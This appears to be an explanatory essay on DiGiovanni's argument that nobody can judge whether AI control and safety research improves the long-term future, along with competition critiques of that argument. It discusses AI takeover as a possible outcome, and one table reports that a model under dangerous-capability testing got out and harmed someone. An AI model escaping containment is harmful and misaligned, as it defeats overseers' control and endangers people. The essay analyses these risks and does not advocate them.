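DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned. He supposes that history will soon settle into one of four states: rule by AIs that have taken over, rule by well-meaning people, rule by malevolent people, or anything else, such as a war that stops humanity from ever settling space. He gives ranges of "wild guesses" for the value of each state and for how much control research changes its probability, which is a couple of percentage points at most. He then picks pairs of estimates from within these ranges.

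| What changes between the two estimates | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule by well-meaning people is worth 0.2 instead of 2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research makes AI takeover 0.5 points likelier instead of 0.5 points less likely | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Only a fifth of the takeovers it prevents lead to rule by well-meaning people, instead of all of them | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

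The top row needs a less drastic change. There, rule by AIs is worth 0.7, and nearly half of the prevented takeovers lead to some other future worth nothing. The research therefore does harm unless rule by well-meaning people is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as rule by AIs.

The table shows that the answer is sensitive to numbers nobody can estimate precisely, but not that the harmful estimates are likely. Also, only an impartial observer of the whole future could accept the 0.7. A takeover that killed everyone alive could score 0.7 if the AIs went on to build something valuable, and few governments would accept that score.

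### Why more research or more time may not help

DiGiovanni thinks two plausible strategies for someone who doesn't know what to do fail for similar reasons: looking for ways to know more later, and aiming only at events whose effects are easy to judge.

Preventing a bad lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover, looks promising because a lock-in would come soon and have large, lasting effects. But trying to prevent one lock-in can cause another. Suppose a project shifts 10% of the probability from AI rule to rule by well-meaning people, and 1% from AI rule to rule by malevolent people. The project does harm overall if malevolent rule is worse than AI rule by more than ten times as much as well-meaning rule is better. DiGiovanni doesn't think anyone can say whether it is.

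Saving money for later means missing any opportunities that exist only now, and other people may copy the example. Research changes which ideas come to mind, so someone who spends a year looking for a robust action may end up trying something worse than they otherwise would have. DiGiovanni admits that raising such side effects sounds like nitpicking, but he thinks it sounds that way because people give too much weight to the effects they intend.

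Another problem with keeping options open is that someone else will choose among them. An official who inherits a new AI agency may have different aims from the people who set it up, and some damage may become irreversible before anyone wiser can act. DiGiovanni suggests that helping the United States win the AI race might strengthen liberal democracy, but that the increased risk of misaligned AI could outweigh this benefit.

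He grants that learning first and acting later would be worthwhile given enough time. But nobody knows how much time there is, and if forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are right, there isn't much.

Imprecise probabilities even weaken the case for gathering free information. Someone with precise probabilities who makes good use of a free test can't expect to be worse off for running it. But Mogensen notes that maximality sometimes permits people with imprecise probabilities to turn free information down.

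### Evidence, models and stories

One can imagine almost any safety measure backfiring, but there is much more reason to take some of these worries seriously than others.

| Measure | How it could backfire | Support for the worry |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests of dangerous abilities | The model gets out and harms someone | It happened to AISI in 2026 |
| Alignment research | It makes AI more useful and speeds up the race | InstructGPT helped to make ChatGPT popular, though rivals might soon have found the same technique |
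| Government powers over AI | Officials use them against critics | Winter and Bullock's reading of the dispute between the US government and Anthropic |
| Inspecting a rival's data centres | A country sees that its rival is close and rushes | Tan's model, with no real case yet |
| Saving money for later | The best moment passes | Depends on forecasts that disagree by decades |
| Cleaner air in schools | People feel safe and relax the rules for laboratories | A story invented for this table |

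The examples towards the bottom have weaker support. AISI could respond to its accident by making its tests safer, so the danger became one more drawback of testing. Nobody can respond to the story about schools, and an opposite story is just as easy to invent, in which clean air makes people take infections more seriously and tighten the rules. Opposing stories like these are examples of simple cluelessness, and they cancel out.

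DiGiovanni argues that we have positive reasons, beyond mere possibility, to expect important considerations on both sides, because people who try to improve the whole future have repeatedly discovered something that reversed their view of a project. This history is a good reason to doubt the value of alignment research, where the same result can make AI both safer and more popular. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the value of an air filter, unless we also count its effects over the next million years.

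### Is the standard too high?

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, held a week of debate on DiGiovanni's argument. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the published essays. The essay competition drew 76 entries, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The three judges gave the top prize of $2,500 to Elliott Thornley but withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This verdict is unsurprising, since the judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni himself and his occasional co-author Jesse Clifton. The organisers had tried to recruit other experts but failed.

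Several critics disputed the first premise. One entrant compared it to telling a weak chess player that no move is justified unless a grandmaster would choose it. The player can't know what a grandmaster would do, but defending the king is still a good reason for a move.

DiGiovanni replies that people need only have more reason, on balance, to expect their idealised selves to reach one conclusion than the other. The chess player meets this standard because players have finished millions of games and learned that an exposed king tends to lose. People trying to improve the whole future have no such record to learn from, since no one has ever seen how an action's effects on it turn out in full.

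Another common reply is that people have to choose something, and doing nothing is a choice too. DiGiovanni agrees, but says that being forced to choose doesn't make either option better. A third reply is that some actions are so obviously better than others that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni trusts that intuition about saving a drowning child, but not about an action's total effect on everyone who will ever live.

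Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, says people may as well assume that the argument is wrong, because if it's right, they lose nothing by ignoring it. This would work if impartial altruism were the only reason to do anything, but DiGiovanni points out that people also have reasons to be honest and compassionate. If the argument is right, someone who ignores it may neglect honesty and compassion for a benefit they have no reason to expect.

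Thornley accepts much more of DiGiovanni's argument but tries to show that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose a government can restrict open AI models, promote them or do nothing. Restriction is worth 11 in one kind of future and −9 in the other, promotion is the reverse, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the probability of the first kind of future could be anywhere from 25% to 90%, neither policy beats doing nothing across the whole range, so maximality permits all three options. But doing nothing is never the best option, because at every probability at least one of the policies has an expected value of 1 or more. Tossing a coin to choose between the policies has an expected value of exactly 1 whatever the probabilities are. The coin toss is therefore better than doing nothing across the whole range, so under maximality impartial altruism does rule out doing nothing.

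Thornley would have people reject options that are not best under any set of probabilities and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one set. Clifton thought the argument was "really neat" but that being best under one set of probabilities is very thin support. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best under one set but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton also doubts that people can tell in practice which options are never best.

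### Can people leave out what they can't foresee?

Another reply is to accept that nobody can judge an action's total effects and act on the effects that people can judge. Philosophers call this bracketing. In one version, the decision-maker asks whether the action would leave each person better or worse off, sets aside everyone for whom there is no answer, and decides based on the rest. For example, a rule for testing medical AI would probably help patients in the next few years. Nobody can say whether it would help or harm someone born in 2400, so the decision-maker sets that person aside.

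A joint second-prize essay, written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defends this version on the grounds that what matters is how actual individuals fare. If one person has a complaint against an action and nobody else has a clear view either way, it seems wrong to overrule that person for the sake of a total.

Mogensen objects that the result depends on who counts as the same person in different futures. DiGiovanni likes the approach but doubts that it will give answers, because a donation for bed nets would be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, with no clear way to balance them. He also thinks the choice of what to set aside can be arbitrary. One donor might count the child saved and set aside the other effects as unknown, while another might count only a slightly lower chance of one particular wonderful future and set aside the rest, including the child.

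A commenter on *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* suggested that bracketing would in practice mean helping people who are already alive, but then noticed some gaps in the reasoning. If bracketing did work this way, someone who started out caring about the next million years would end up supporting much the same AI policies as an ordinary voter.

### Does the range have to be so wide?

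DiGiovanni thinks hardly any real probability is precise, but he doesn't think people should stop making everyday decisions. The chance of rain might be anywhere from 60% to 80%, but people should take an umbrella either way. In the discussion of the competition, he explained that the best short-term choice is usually the same across a range like this, but that this isn't true of choices about the whole future.

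In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) asks at what point people can no longer trust their judgement. They trust it about next week, and DiGiovanni says they can't trust it about the cosmos, but many decisions about AI lie somewhere in between. Buhler thinks even an impartial altruist can justifiably prefer one option in at least some contrived cases, so the argument can't hold for every possible choice. DiGiovanni thinks it probably holds for every real choice between two actions today, and that much better evidence might one day change this.

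West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. People may know the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them, and West argues that we can estimate how much they are missing. This approach suits questions such as whether a safety rule has an obvious loophole. It is less useful for questions that depend on facts nobody has yet, such as how a superintelligence would behave.

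Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the range for AI safety isn't wide enough to matter. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how often such work could backfire.

The most constructive reply keeps the wide range and changes the rule. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, points out that a single outlying probability can turn a clear preference into no preference at all. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One simple formula takes the difference between the middles of two ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. For a measure worth between −5 and +8, compared with doing nothing, this gives

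1.5 / 6.5 ≈ 0.23

which is a weak preference for acting. If the range were +1 to +8, the score would be about 1.29, and anything above 1 means that the ranges don't overlap.

This rule is only as reliable as the estimates of the range's two ends. If the low end were −9 instead of −5, the midpoint would fall to −0.5 and the rule would favour doing nothing. DiGiovanni sees no reason to think that the upper end is further from zero than the lower end when the whole future is at stake. Clifton also found that adding the same unrelated consequence to both options can reverse the rule's ranking of them. Vinding accepts this but thinks maximality's faults are worse.

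Vinding also argues that building up money and knowledge for later is better supported than most strategies, because it lets people act on considerations they haven't discovered yet. DiGiovanni replies that the side effects could still be larger than this benefit. Vinding thinks large side effects of unknown direction weaken a preference, while DiGiovanni thinks they remove it. Vinding's view fits better with how people treat other evidence. For example, a doctor trusts a poor study less but doesn't have to ignore it. But the doctor knows roughly how often poor studies mislead, and nobody knows how often evidence about plans for the far future does.

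### What a government can still do

A government answers to people alive now, who care about their children and grandchildren. It doesn't have to know how a testing rule will affect the number of minds in other galaxies. DiGiovanni accepts this limit on his argument, and in *Should you go with your best guess?* he suggests that the problem may be the enormous ambition of weighing all consequences impartially, not the maximality rule.

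Over a horizon of decades, a government can often narrow the range by looking at what similar measures have done. Suppose experience with software repairs showed that a security programme had between a 60% and a 90% chance of helping. At the stakes in the first example, its expected value would be between +2 and +8, so it would be the better choice even under maximality.

The objection still applies to a government that ignores the far future, because who builds powerful AI, and when, could affect living people within a few years, and there is no record of similar events to consult. A longer American lead might allow time for caution or frighten China into rushing. A measure that works mainly by changing the race therefore has a wide range of possible effects. The range is narrower for fixing software or cleaning the air, because most of the effects on citizens don't depend on how the race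 turns out.

### What is left for someone who cares about the whole future

The consequences for an impartial altruist depend on which part of the argument they reject. Someone who accepts bracketing should probably concentrate on near-term welfare. Someone who thinks people should always form a best guess has to include the strange considerations too, however awkward, such as how well AIs would run the universe. Someone who prefers Vinding's rule can support safety work, but with less confidence than before.

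Someone who accepts the whole argument can still do safety work, because maximality permits it. They may choose it for other reasons, such as a promise to colleagues or concern for people now alive. But they can't honestly tell a donor that the work will probably improve the next million years.

The same limit applies to everyone who uses the far future to argue about AI, including people who want to build it quickly for the sake of trillions of future lives. It also affects the earlier estimate that the launch of a superintelligence with a 20% risk should be delayed about 29 years if the only aim is for humanity to survive. That estimate depends on how fast safety work cuts the risk and how likely other dangers are to end humanity. If someone's evidence allows a wide range for both, the best delay could be anything from zero to many decades, and considering the far future gives them no reason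 to choose one date over another.
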